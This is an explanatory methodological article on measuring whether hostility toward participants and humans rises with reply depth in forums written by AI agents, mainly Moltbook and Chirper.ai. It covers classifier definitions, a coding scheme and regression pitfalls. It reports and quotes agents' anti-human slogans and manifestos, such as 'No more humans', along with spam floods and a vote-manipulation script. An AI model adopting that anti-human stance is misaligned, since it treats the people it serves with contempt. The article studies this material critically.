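# Measuring whether hostility grows with reply depth in forum threads written by AI agents

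## Forums written by AI agents, and how a thread grows

On some internet forums, AI agents write every post and reply. An agent is a program that uses a language model to read the forum and post to it, usually after a human operator has set it up. Agents reply to posts and to other replies, forming threads that look much like those on Reddit or X.

Researchers have begun to ask whether these threads grow more hostile as replies accumulate. "Hostility" can mean rude language, contempt, open antagonism towards another participant, or an unfavourable view of humans as a group. It is fairly easy to compare the share of hostile comments near the top of threads with the share further down. It is much harder to establish escalation, meaning that the exchange itself caused the rise, because several other things can cause the same rise.

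### Chirper.ai and Moltbook

Most of the evidence from live sites comes from two of them. The older one, Chirper.ai, resembles X. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) covers its English posts from April 2023 to May 2024, about 7 million from 32,000 agents. An agent normally starts from a "backstory", a short prompt that gives it a personality, though 4,805 of the agents had none. The software then repeatedly prompts the agent to pick its next action from a menu: write a post, search the web, look up trending posts or posts that tag it, like or dislike something, reply, follow or unfollow. Each agent also has a memory of its earlier posts and actions.

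Moltbook resembles Reddit. Its agents post in topic communities ("submolts"), vote posts up or down, comment on them and reply to each other's comments. The site opened on January 27, 2026 and stayed almost empty for three days. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Humans welcome to observe* (2026) that the total number of posts then rose from 429 to 8,000 on January 30 and reached 44,411 by the end of the next day. Meta announced on March 10 that it was acquiring the site, as Sobhan reported in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (2026). Meta disclosed no price, and the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were due to start at its AI research division on March 16, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026).

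Moltbook is still running, on a much smaller scale than at its peak. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed it until October 6, 2026 and counted 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 agents. By then agents were adding roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, and activity was slowly declining. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen by more than a factor of ten. Spam bots flooded 33,578 posts, which make up only 0.8% of all posts but hold about half of the stored comments, so a curve drawn from the raw data would reflect the spam about as much as the conversation.

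Much of the published work on Moltbook covers only its first days or weeks, during the launch craze, so the findings may not hold for the quieter site that exists now.

### From a scheduled check to a posted comment

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active in the background on the operator's own machine. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent starts posting. The operator installs a Moltbook add-on, the agent registers with a single request to the site, and the operator confirms the account by email and with a post on X. The add-on also contains an instruction to add Moltbook to the checklist that OpenClaw works through at regular intervals, so the agent can then visit and post without being asked.

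When the timer goes off, OpenClaw starts the agent, which downloads Moltbook's instructions for each visit from the site's server. (The instruction file has changed several times. On February 5, 2026, for instance, the interval between visits dropped from four hours to thirty minutes.) As instructed, the agent requests the feed, a list of posts that the site can rank by votes. OpenClaw passes the text of one post to the language model, which generates a comment. OpenClaw then sends the comment to Moltbook, where it appears beneath the post. The agent may also write a post of its own before the visit ends.

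The most important step for hostility is when the language model generates the comment. Anything that influences the wording must be either in the model itself or in its context window, the text it receives as input when writing the comment. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, in each part of one representative OpenClaw agent's context window. The general system prompt took up about 9,600 tokens and the descriptions of the agent's tools about 8,000. Files describing the agent's identity, its user and its settings added some 3,400, the record of its dealings with Moltbook 3,750, and the freshly downloaded instructions 500. The context window therefore holds roughly 25,300 tokens before any post from the feed is added. A post of 200 tokens, about the median for posts with some substance,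 makes up less than 0.8% of the total.

Dube and colleagues conclude that the fixed material largely determines what agents write, but the token count alone is weak support for that. When one agent comments on two posts in the same visit, nearly all of those 25,300 tokens are the same both times, and the post is the main difference. A small share of the input can still determine whether the comment is friendly or contemptuous. The count also comes from a single agent, and operators can make identity files as long and unusual as they like.

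The same inspection also showed that text from the feed stays in the agent's context only for the current visit. Unless the agent writes a note into its own memory files, it keeps nothing of the conversation for the next check. An agent insulted at noon will therefore usually come back at half past twelve with no record of the insult, apart from what it downloads again from the thread. If quarrels on Moltbook escalate, they must do so mostly through the visible text. On Chirper.ai, agents keep a memory of what they have done, so an old quarrel can also influence a new reply through that memory.

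### Posts, parents and depth

The comments beneath a post form a tree. Here is a small invented one:

- Post P (depth 0): my operator deleted my notes overnight.
  - Comment A (depth 1), answering P: humans never ask first.
    - Comment C (depth 2), answering A: they never will, so stop expecting it.
      - Comment D (depth 3), answering C: mine asks every time.
  - Comment B (depth 1), answering P: here is a script that makes backups.

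The thread is the post and everything beneath it. A comment's parent is the text it answers, so P is the parent of A and B, and C is the parent of D. Reply depth is the number of reply steps from the original post, though some studies start counting one step later. Zerhoudi and colleagues use both methods. They give a direct comment depth 1 when they describe the shape of threads, but in their analysis of arguments they give the link between a post and its first comment depth 0.

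Depth is easy to confuse with posting time and thread size. Comment B would still be at depth 1 if it arrived a day after D, and fifty more direct replies to P would not make the thread any deeper. Any escalation in this example would occur along the branch from P through A and C to D. B is not on that branch, but a simple average by depth groups it with A.

Most real threads on Moltbook are flatter than this one. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of threads with at least one comment contain only direct replies to the post, and about 0.5% reach depth 3. (Their main crawl missed some nested comments, so these figures probably understate depth somewhat.) Of the 2.8 million comments that Dube and colleagues collected, 94.7% were at depth 1, 5.2% at depth 2 and 0.08% at depth 3 or beyond. That last group has little more than 2,000 comments from which to measure hostility in deep replies.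 Busy threads tend to be deeper, and De Marzo and colleagues found a median maximum depth of 3 in discussions with 25 to 99 comments, but additional comments made these threads wider and hardly any deeper.

### What one hostile post leaves open

Public interest in forums written by AI agents began with screenshots of Moltbook posts that appeared to show agents turning against humanity. These spread widely on human social media in the site's first days. One post seemed to rally other agents around a secret language that humans could not read, but The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people had staged it. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes asking a copy of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to take part, and its comments were much like the others. That makes it plausible that agents wrote the ordinary comments, but it is only weak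 evidence that they wrote the spectacular ones.

The hostility went beyond a few staged posts. Jiang and colleagues had a language model label 44,376 posts from the first five days and found anti-human ideology among the risky material. The title of one of the ten most upvoted posts included "We Did Not Come Here to Obey", but it began with the name of a cryptocurrency token that another post in the top ten promoted. Similar hostility had appeared on Chirper.ai years before. Hashemi and Macy found that humans were the seventh most popular topic there and one of the most toxic, and that the agents' hashtags included both #KillAllHumans and #SaveHumanity.

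But these observations are about posts or topics. Jiang and colleagues recorded the text of each post but only the number of comments beneath it. If a post declaring that humans are obsolete has forty comments, the commenters may have tried to outdo it, left greetings and links to their own projects, or told the author to calm down. A screenshot of the post, or its row in a table of labelled posts, would look the same in each case. To tell these cases apart, someone has to label the replies and record each one's position in the tree.

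### When a rising curve means escalation

Suppose a classifier, meaning any program that labels text, has marked each comment as hostile or not, and the share of hostile comments rises from 5% at reply depth 1 to 10% at depth 4. This rise supports the conclusion that the agents make each other more hostile only if the labels are equally valid at every depth, the deep and shallow comments are comparable, and the replies respond to what came before.

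Labels come first because a change in the classifier's errors with depth can produce the entire measured rise in hostility. Suppose 4% of comments are hostile at every depth, and the classifier catches all of them. If it also wrongly marks 1% of the harmless comments at depth 1 and 6% of those at depth 4, the marked share will rise from about 5% to about 10%. Errors could plausibly vary like this because a deep reply may be short, may be hard to understand without its parent, or may quote a hostile sentence in order to reject it.

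Classifiers also have particular trouble with agents' writing. Dube and colleagues applied an emotion classifier trained on human writing to agents' posts, and its most common label after neutral was fear. They read about 210 of the substantive posts it had marked as fearful, and only 6.2% concerned a concrete technical risk. Much of the rest was uncertainty and brooding about the agent's own existence. They conclude that the classifier was detecting a cautious, hedging way of writing. If such writing became more common deeper in a thread, measured fear would rise with depth.

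Whether deep and shallow comments are comparable depends on which threads reach each depth. Suppose that, at every depth, 2% of comments are hostile in 90 calm threads and 20% are hostile in 10 quarrelsome ones. Each thread has the same number of direct comments, but only the quarrelsome threads continue to depth 4. The hostile share then rises from 3.8% at depth 1 to 20% at depth 4, although no thread became more hostile as it grew.

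Something similar seems to happen with topics on Moltbook. Dube and colleagues measured how similar comments were to the original post, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The average rose from 0.230 at depth 1 to 0.335 at depth 3. The researchers' explanation is that threads that stick to their subject last longer, so the rise need not mean that agents gradually return to it. Hostility could easily follow the same pattern, because it differs so much between subjects. Jiang and colleagues labeled 93% of technology posts from the site's first days as safe, compared with 40% of politics posts. If political threads ran deeper than technical ones, that alone would make measured hostility rise with depth.

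The remaining condition is that replies respond to what came before, which can be assumed on a human forum but is in doubt on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier that looks for argumentative links, such as support, disagreement or paraphrase, and found none between comment and post in 64.6% of cases. They also note that half of all first comments arrive within a minute, but this is weak evidence because a language model can read a post and answer it in seconds. The 64.6% figure is more troubling, but it doesn't mean that two thirds of comments ignore the post. The classifier was trained on human debates, and a joke or a word of sympathy can respond to a post without arguing for or against it.

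Evidence from further down the tree is mixed. Dube and colleagues found that comments at depth 2 resemble their parents more closely (0.477 on the same similarity scale) than direct comments resemble the post, which suggests that agents respond to the content of the comments they are answering. However, two stock pleasantries would also score as similar, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of replies with no argumentative link grows as chains get longer.

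If an agent would have written the same insult under any parent, its reply is not evidence of escalation, however deep it is in the thread. The insult could come from the agent's identity file; the one that Dube and colleagues inspected contains the lines "Have opinions" and "Push back when it matters". For a single reply, this can't be determined from a forum's records, because they contain each reply under only one parent. An experiment can test it by keeping the agent, its files and its instructions fixed, replacing a hostile parent with a friendly one, and regenerating the reply enough times to separate the parent's effect from the model's ordinary randomness.

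## Toxicity, contempt and stance toward humans

Measuring how hostility changes with reply depth requires first defining hostility. Studies of agent forums have measured several different things, sometimes under the same name, and within a single thread one measure can rise while another falls.

Toxicity is rude or disrespectful language likely to make someone leave a discussion. It depends on how the author writes, regardless of their opinions. Contempt means treating a person or group as inferior or worthless, which a writer can do without using rude words. Conflict is open antagonism toward another participant. Stance toward humans is whether a text is favourable, neutral or unfavourable to humans as a group, regardless of its tone.

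"Conflict" has the least settled meaning of the four. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counted 74,138 keyword mentions of conflict in 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments that Moltbook's agents wrote between January 28 and February 5, 2026. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for argumentative links between texts and classed only 0.01% of them as conflict, while *MoltNet* (2026) treats conflict as an emotion. These figures need not agree, since a post about a war may well contain a conflict keyword without attacking anyone.

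### Four test comments

Four invented comments show how far the definitions come apart:

- A, a courteous claim: "With respect to everyone's operators, humans are too slow and too biased to make these decisions. It would be kinder to leave them to us."
- B, an insult in defence of humans: "Humans built you, you brainless script, and they deserve better than your whining."
- C, a criticised slur: "'Meatbag' is a slur. Please stop using it for the people who run our servers."
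- D, a role-played villain: "I am Emperor Toaster tonight. Kneel, fleshlings! My army marches at dawn."

The scores below come from applying the written definitions by hand. Stance is scored +1, 0 or -1, as it was for Chirper.ai. Jiang and colleagues built the five-level scale for Moltbook. The keyword list is invented and contains "meatbag" and "fleshling".

| Comment | Toxicity | Contempt | Conflict | Stance | Five-level scale | Keyword match |
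|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes, for humans | no | -1 | 3, Manipulative | no |
| B | yes | yes, for an agent | yes | +1 | 2, Toxic | no |
| C | no | no | no | +1 | 0, Safe | yes |
| D | yes | yes, for humans | no | -1, in character | 1, Edgy | yes |

No two columns match on all four comments. The keyword list flags C, which defends humans, but misses A, the only comment that seriously argues against them.

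Suppose a thread opens with comments like A and ends with replies like B. Its toxicity rises with depth while its stance toward humans goes from -1 to +1. A researcher with only a toxicity score would correctly report that the thread got nastier, but readers could easily conclude that the agents were turning against humans when they were becoming more favorable to humans.

Some of these scores are open to dispute, because definitions of toxicity differ too. *Jagged Judges* (2026) gives language models a policy that includes "implicit toxicity", which covers seemingly neutral statements that marginalise a group. Under that policy, A is arguably toxic despite its polite wording. The policy exempts direct quotes for analysis, so C still counts as harmless.

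D is the hardest case. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook: After The First Weekend* suggests setting aside whether an agent "really" means what it posts and asking about causes and effects instead. For example, if an agent complains that its human makes it work on a tedious cryptocurrency site, one would ask whether that site exists. That is sensible, but a coder who has only the thread usually can't answer such questions. The coder can only record whether the text is presented as fiction, and many performances aren't. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that Moltbook's anti-human manifestos came overwhelmingly from agents with strong signs of direct human prompting, and such a manifesto can look sincere.

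### The five-level scale on Moltbook

Jiang and colleagues gave each post from Moltbook's first five days one of five labels.

| Level | Definition | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Safe | Normal discussion | 73.01% |
| 1, Edgy | Irony, exaggeration or mild provocation | 8.41% |
| 2, Toxic | Harassment, insults, hate speech, discrimination, demeaning language | 10.44% |
| 3, Manipulative | Love-bombing, anti-human rhetoric, fear appeals, exclusion, demands for obedience | 6.71% |
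| 4, Malicious | Scams, privacy leaks, instructions for abuse | 1.43% |

Two trained raters developed the scale on 100 posts. To measure how well they agreed, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. In the first round it was 0.82 for the topic of a post but only 0.44 for its toxicity level. The raters then discussed the unclear cases, rewrote the guidelines and labelled the same posts again, which raised the toxicity kappa to 0.75. After these changes, it was a decent 0.71 on the rest of their random sample of 381 posts. If the raters used the five levels about as often as the table shows, they would agree on 56% of posts by chance, and a kappa of 0.71 corresponds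 to agreement on about 87%.

GPT-5.2 then labelled the whole dataset. Its accuracy on the 381 posts was 91.86%, with no separate figures for the scheme's two tasks. At the rates in the table, labelling every post Safe would be right about 73% of the time on the toxicity task, and the sample would contain only about 26 Manipulative posts and 5 Malicious ones, too few to establish how well the model recognises either.

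The toxic share was 36.86% for politics, 30.29% for "Viewpoint" (abstract opinion about philosophy, power or aesthetics) and 10.15% for socialising. Economic posts had the largest malicious share, 6.34%.

The Viewpoint figure is high mostly because of a single hour. Of the 4,634 Toxic posts in the dataset, 3,987 appeared between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on January 31, and 647 appeared in all other hours combined. Even if all 647 were among the 6,010 Viewpoint posts from outside that hour, the toxic share of those posts would be below 11%. Across all topics, excluding the hour reduces the toxic share from 10.4% to about 1.8%.

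One agent, Hackerclaw, may be responsible for much of this. It published 4,535 nearly identical posts with slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans", often less than ten seconds apart. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many of these posts fell in the peak hour, but many probably did.

The flood also exposes a problem with the scale. Anti-human rhetoric is defined as level 3, but only 2,977 posts in the dataset have that label, so more than 1,500 of Hackerclaw's posts must have received a different one. "No more humans" also fits level 2, which includes hate speech, and each post can have only one level. Counting level 3 posts will therefore miss much of the anti-human rhetoric, and using level 2 to measure rudeness will include slogans that insult nobody in the thread. Averaging the levels by reply depth would be even worse, because courteous comment A would count as more toxic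 than the insult in B.

### What "manipulative" includes

Level 3 also contains much that is unrelated to humans. Its most distinctive words include "upvote", "happy" and "this_post_id", an identifier found in scripts with instructions for agents to vote for a post. A rise in the Manipulative share could therefore mean more begging for votes.

10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) applied almost the same definitions as Jiang and colleagues to 228,684 posts from January 28 to February 13. It classed 18.28% as toxic, manipulative or malicious, compared with 18.58% in the data of Jiang and colleagues. The totals nearly match, but 10a Labs found more Manipulative posts (12.88%) than Toxic ones (3.7%), whereas Jiang and colleagues found the reverse. Without the peak hour, the Jiang data has about 1.8% Toxic and 5.4% Manipulative posts, so Manipulative posts are the larger class in both datasets.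 A burst of posts in one hour may therefore explain much of the difference in the mix, though the Manipulative shares remain far apart.

Reviewers at 10a Labs checked about 400 posts by hand and disagreed with the model most often about the Manipulative class. The company warns that this class may be too broad when applied to agent communities. That is plausible, because agents often mention instructions, obedience and control when they are only discussing their own settings.

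### Toxicity and stance on Chirper.ai

Hashemi and Macy's study of Chirper.ai is more useful for this purpose because they measured toxicity and stance separately. They used Google's Perspective API to score texts for toxicity from 0 to 1, and counted anything above 0.5 as toxic. By this measure, 9,813 agents (31%) had written at least one toxic post.

This percentage can make toxicity seem more common than it is. The average agent in the dataset wrote about 220 posts. If every post had the same independent one in 600 chance of being toxic, 31% of agents with that many posts would have at least one toxic post. Agents do differ, and Hashemi and Macy found that most toxic posts came from moderately toxic agents rather than from a few extreme ones. But the share of agents who have ever been toxic doesn't measure the share of posts that are toxic, and it will grow over time even if no agent's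 behaviour changes.

For stance, they gave GPT-4o mini each post about humans and asked whether its author's opinion of humans was positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant. They discarded the irrelevant posts and scored the others +1, -1 or 0. An agent's leaning is the average over its posts:

leaning = (sum of the stance scores) / (number of scored posts)

An agent with three positive posts and one negative post has a leaning of (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Leanings clustered clearly around -1 and +1, and Hashemi and Macy conclude that the community was polarised about humans.

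An agent with one scored post can only have a leaning of -1, 0 or +1, so agents who rarely mention humans will cluster at -1 and +1 unless many posts are neutral. Hashemi and Macy required at least five political posts per agent for their analysis of political networks, but they describe no such minimum for the leaning toward humans. Their appendix on the stance labels gives the prompt and the reasons for choosing the model, but no comparison with human raters.

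Still, the positive and negative poles are unlikely to be pure noise. In a test with equal numbers of positive and negative agents, a model given only an agent's backstory predicted the sign of the agent's leaning correctly 83% of the time. Adding the posts and leanings of connected agents raised this to 85%. Much of an agent's attitude to humans was apparently predictable from its starting personality, so a hostile reply deep in a thread may reflect that personality rather than the reply's depth.

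Compared with all posts, posts about humans showed 25.5% less joy and more anger (5%), disgust (3.1%) and fear (2.9%), but also 12.5% more optimism. Hashemi and Macy interpret this as a negative leaning overall, but the figures are about equally consistent with a split into two camps. Emotion is also an indirect measure of stance, because an agent can be angry on behalf of humans or optimistic about replacing them.

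The hashtags also need careful interpretation. #KillAllHumans involved 91 agents and referred to a fictional "Human Extinction Celebration", so at least part of it was role-play. #AIRights involved 1,833 agents, and its users called for equality and described the relationship with humans as symbiotic. A classifier could label some #AIRights posts as favourable to humans and others as complaints against them.

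### Twenty-one to one, or widespread hostility?

Zhang and colleagues used keywords to count posts for and against humans. They found 13,644 pro-human posts (9.92% of all posts) and 646 anti-human posts (0.47%), a ratio of 21 to 1. They described the anti-human posts as marginal and often satirical.

Riegler and Gautam (2026) provide the other side of the apparent dispute in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*. They studied 19,802 posts from January 28 to 31, rated the site's overall risk as "critical" and listed anti-human manifestos among their main findings. Zerhoudi and colleagues summarise this in their own words as "widespread anti-human sentiment". When Riegler and Gautam discuss the manifestos, they use "widespread" to describe the engagement that the upvotes might reflect, and they mention vote manipulation as another explanation for the upvotes.

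The choice of sample explains little of the gap. Both teams used the Moltbook Observatory archive, which Riegler and Gautam had built, but Zhang and colleagues covered five more days. Even if all 646 anti-human posts that Zhang and colleagues found dated from the first four days, they would equal only about 3% of the posts that Riegler and Gautam analysed.

Whether a study counts posts or upvotes matters far more. Riegler and Gautam don't report what share of posts were anti-human. They name four such posts, with scores between 30,282 and 315,446, totaling about 475,000 upvotes. Their risk table combines offensive usernames and anti-human manifestos in one category, with a count of "7+". Seven posts out of 19,802 would be 0.04%, less than a tenth of the rate that Zhang and colleagues found. Neither study shows that hostility to humans was common as a share of posts, and the impression of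 a hostile site comes from counting upvotes.

Those upvotes are hard to interpret. Riegler and Gautam give "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE" a score of 65,306, while Zhang and colleagues give the same post a score of 190. Zhang and colleagues also describe a post containing working code that exploited the voting system by sending 50 vote requests at once. A high score on Moltbook at the time was therefore weak evidence that many agents had read a post, let alone agreed with it.

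Definitions account for some of the rest. Two thirds of the 475,000 upvotes went to "A Message from Shellraiser", which Riegler and Gautam list as anti-human. Jiang and colleagues cite it as an example of religion-like rhetoric, with central authority, hierarchy and a mission. Both descriptions may be fair, but a coder who accepted only the second would exclude most of the upvotes counted as support for anti-human views.

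Zhang and colleagues also don't publish the word lists behind their keyword count, and about 90% of posts matched neither list. If 3% of the unmatched posts were anti-human but, like comment A, used words missing from the lists, the ratio would fall from 21:1 to about 3:1.

Hackerclaw's 4,535 "No more humans" posts fall within the period that Zhang and colleagues studied, yet they found only 646 anti-human posts in total. Either their archive lacked most of Hackerclaw's posts or their keywords did not match the phrase. The first explanation is more likely, since the worst duplicate poster that Riegler and Gautam found in that archive had only 59 duplicates. Adding the missing posts from this one agent would change the ratio to about 2.6 to 1. Anyone reporting such a ratio should also count authors, and should count near-identical texts once.

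Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, used a third way of counting and got very different results. They looked only for general claims about humans, in an archive of 1.08 million Moltbook posts and 1.11 million comments. They selected sentences that named humans as a group and were phrased as generalisations, such as "humans are..." or "why do humans always...". They then used GPT-5.1 to classify whether each sentence really made a broad claim, its topic, and whether it was negative, neutral or positive.

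Of the 5,248 sentences that judged humans on competence, autonomy, friendliness or morality, 73% were negative and 16% positive. Negative judgments outnumbered positive ones by more than four to one, roughly the reverse of what the keyword ratio suggests. (The negative rates that Xu and colleagues plot over time are lower, between 40% and 46%, presumably because they use a wider denominator.)

These results are compatible. The 73% amounts to about 3,800 sentences, which would appear in at most 0.4% of the posts in the archive. So agents seldom generalised unfavourably about humans, but most of the generalisations they did make were unfavourable. Many of the pro-human posts may have expressed thanks or affection for a particular operator, and an agent can be fond of its operator while thinking little of humans in general.

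### Contempt and dehumanising language

The judgments of competence are the closest of these measurements to contempt. Of the 5,248 sentences, 53.4% were negative about human competence, and Xu and colleagues describe them as repeatedly casting humans as unreliable, slow or cognitively limited. But a negative judgment isn't always contemptuous. "Humans are slow at arithmetic" is unflattering but correct, while "Humans are too stupid to deserve a vote" treats a supposed weakness as proof of lower worth. A label for negative competence applies to both sentences, so measuring contempt requires a separate label.

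The broader toxicity schemes have the opposite problem, because they merge contempt with other kinds of abuse. Jiang and colleagues place "demeaning language" in the same level as harassment and insults. The policy in *Jagged Judges* includes mockery and dehumanising language in its definition of toxicity. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) asks whether a Reddit entry attacks, demeans, threatens or expresses hate toward a person, an identity group or a group defined by affiliation. These are reasonable definitions of abuse, but readers can't tell from a single label whether the writer was contemptuous or merely furious. Agreement figures for the merged label, such as the kappa of 0.71 on Moltbook, also don't establish that raters can agree about contempt.

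*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) used a detector to label toxicity and its target separately in human posts about AI, and compared the results with human labels for 766 posts, 112 of which raters had marked as toxic. Most of the difficulty was in distinguishing strong criticism from toxicity. Only 5 of 88 posts involved confusion about which side was attacking which. In one general sample, the detector flagged 3.1% of posts as toxic, while human raters marked 1.8%. If the same holds for posts by agents, coders should find it easier to agree on the target of a harsh remark than on whether it is toxic.

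Identifying the target of hostility may be harder on an agent forum. Xu and colleagues noticed that "people" on Moltbook often means other agents, as in "the right people are posting real things", and they excluded sentences in which it was the only word for humans. Dehumanisation is also harder to measure, because comparing a person with a machine can be degrading, while the same comparison is accurate for an agent. An agent that calls humans "biological" may be insulting them or just distinguishing them from itself. Coders therefore have to look for a claim of lower worth, since the comparison alone isn't enough to show dehumanisation.

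None of the studies discussed here reports contempt or stance toward humans by reply depth. Jiang and colleagues and 10a Labs labelled posts, Hashemi and Macy averaged stance by agent, and Xu and colleagues analysed sentences. Zhang and colleagues counted both anti-human keywords and reply depths but did not combine them. Their "harmful behaviors" category matched 7.53% of posts and 3.50% of comments. The lower rate for comments may not mean that hostility falls after depth 0, because the category identifies a topic and, if comments are shorter than posts, they have fewer chances to contain a keyword.

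Other researchers have measured sentiment, which is easier to compute. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, compared the sentiment of Moltbook posts with that of their replies. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) plots measurements on Moltbook by comment rank, which differs from reply depth. Neither study's measurements can substitute for a measure of stance. If an agent answers a furious manifesto against humans with "Agreed. This is a practical necessity", the sentiment changes from negative to roughly neutral while the stance stays the same.

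### A codebook for replies

A study of reply depth can avoid most of these problems by giving every text five separate labels. Coders should read each reply with its parent post, because "Exactly" means something different under a manifesto than under a joke.

| Label | Values | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | civil, harsh, toxic | Judge the manner only. Strong criticism without insult, threat or abuse is harsh. |
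| Target | participant, humans as a group, another person or group, an idea, none | Record what the harsh, toxic or contemptuous words are aimed at. Check whether "people" means humans or agents. |
| Contempt | yes, no | Choose yes only if the text treats its target as inferior or worthless. Naming a specific weakness is not enough. |
| Stance toward humans | +1, 0, -1, not expressed | Judge the view of humans as a group. Praise or complaints about one operator do not count. |
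| Voice | own, quoting, role-play | Record whether the text visibly quotes someone else or speaks as a character. |

When a text quotes someone, the other labels should describe what the author does with the quotation, so comment C remains civil and favourable to humans. If a whole text is in character, they should describe the character's words, which makes comment D toxic, contemptuous and unfavourable to humans, with "role-play" recorded beside it. One reason is practical, since the text may contain no other voice to judge. Another is that an agent further down the thread receives the villain's words, whatever their author intended. Researchers can calculate each result with and without role-play to see whether it changes.

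Conflict is present when the tone is harsh or toxic and the target is another participant, so it does not need a separate label. For example, "you are a fraud" is conflict, but "your argument fails" is not, because it criticizes an idea.

At least two raters should label a trial set independently, discuss their disagreements, revise the rules and then label fresh texts. They should report kappa separately for each label, because a combined figure could hide poor agreement on contempt behind good agreement on tone. The category "harsh" is for the boundary that caused the most trouble in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. Researchers should draw the depth curve for tone twice, once counting harsh replies as hostile and once counting them as not hostile. If hostility rises with depth in only one version, the result depends on how harsh replies are counted.

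## Statistics for escalation in a reply tree

Once every comment has a label, a researcher still has to choose a statistic, and different statistics can give opposite answers about the same threads. Four different patterns have gone by the name of escalation:

- by reply depth: the hostile share is higher further down the tree;
- by order of arrival: the hostile share is higher among a thread's later comments, wherever they sit in the tree;
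- by thread size: long threads have a larger hostile share than short ones;
- from parent to reply: replies to hostile comments are hostile more often than replies to other comments.

Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, measured how toxicity varied with thread length and over the course of a thread, using about 500 million human comments from eight platforms. They grouped threads by number of comments and found that the share of toxic comments rose with thread length in almost every dataset. They then took the longer threads, sorted the comments by time, cut each thread into equal intervals and averaged the toxic share of each interval over all threads. This average stayed mostly flat, so long threads were more toxic than short ones but did not generally become more toxic as they went on. This may be because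 divisive subjects attract both insults and more comments.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* covers the other two patterns with 1.25 million news comments labeled by human raters. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points per level of reply depth, but it rose by 0.15 points each time the number of comments in a thread doubled. Replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to other comments. Depending on the statistic, a researcher could use the same labels to report that discussions become slightly less toxic, that they become slightly more toxic, or that toxicity spreads readily from comments to their replies.

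The rise with thread size is the slope from a regression of each thread's hostile share (the fraction of its comments that are hostile) on the base-2 logarithm of its number of comments. The slope is therefore the change in hostile share each time thread size doubles. The regression has to use the share because longer threads are more likely to contain at least one hostile comment even when hostility is random. If each comment independently has a 5% chance of being hostile, 23% of threads with 5 comments will contain at least one hostile comment, compared with 92% of threads with 50.

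### The depth slope and the within-thread slope

Let y be 1 for a hostile comment and 0 for any other, and let d be the comment's reply depth. The depth slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits y to d:

depth slope = 100 × Σ (d − mean d)(y − mean y) / Σ (d − mean d)²

Both sums run over all comments, and the factor of 100 converts the result to percentage points per level. Comments far from the mean depth have the most weight, so a few very long chains can move the slope a lot. *"You" Is Not Toxic* limits this by treating every depth above 10 as 10. A straight line can hide a rise that stops after two levels, so readers also need the hostile share and comment count at each depth.

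The within-thread slope replaces the overall means with the means of the comment's own thread:

within-thread slope = 100 × Σ (d − thread mean of d)(y − thread mean of y) / Σ (d − thread mean of d)²

A regression with thread fixed effects, which give each thread its own baseline level of hostility, produces the same number. A thread whose comments are all at one depth adds nothing to either sum. Most Moltbook threads contain only direct comments, so they drop out if the analysis excludes the original posts. If it includes the posts, each of these threads adds a comparison between the post and its comments, and together these comparisons can dominate the slope.

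The two slopes differ when only the quarrelsome threads get deep, as in the earlier example. The table shows an invented forum of this kind, leaving out depth 2 to keep the arithmetic short.

| Threads | Comments at depth 1 | Hostile | Comments at depth 3 | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 900 | 45 (5%) | 0 | |
| Heated | 100 | 25 (25%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |
| All | 1,000 | 70 (7%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |

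The pooled share of hostile replies rises from 7% to 25% over two levels, a depth slope of 9 percentage points per level. The calm threads have no replies at depth 3, so they drop out of the within-thread calculation. The heated threads are 25% hostile at both depths, so the within-thread slope is correctly zero.

In Simpson's paradox, which is common in data from online platforms, a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within subgroups. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) describes a case on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In the pooled data, answers that users wrote later in a session were more likely to be accepted as the best answer, but among sessions of equal length, later answers were less likely to be accepted. Short sessions had lower acceptance rates and contributed nothing to the later positions, just as the calm threads contribute nothing to depth 3.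 On Reddit, *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) found that the average comment became shorter over the years, although comments became longer within every cohort of users who had joined in the same year. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) recommends analysing the subgroups separately in such cases, which thread fixed effects do by treating each thread as a subgroup.

But the within-thread slope can also be wrong. Imagine 100 threads in which every comment has a 10% chance of being hostile. If the first comment is hostile, it gets no reply. Otherwise it gets exactly one reply, and the thread ends there. Ten threads end at depth 1 with a hostile comment, and 90 continue to depth 2, where 9 comments are hostile. The pooled share is 10% at both depths, so the pooled slope is correctly zero. With thread fixed effects, only the 90 threads with two comments contribute to the within-thread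 slope. In those threads, none of the first comments and 10% of the second comments are hostile, so the slope is 10 percentage points per level.

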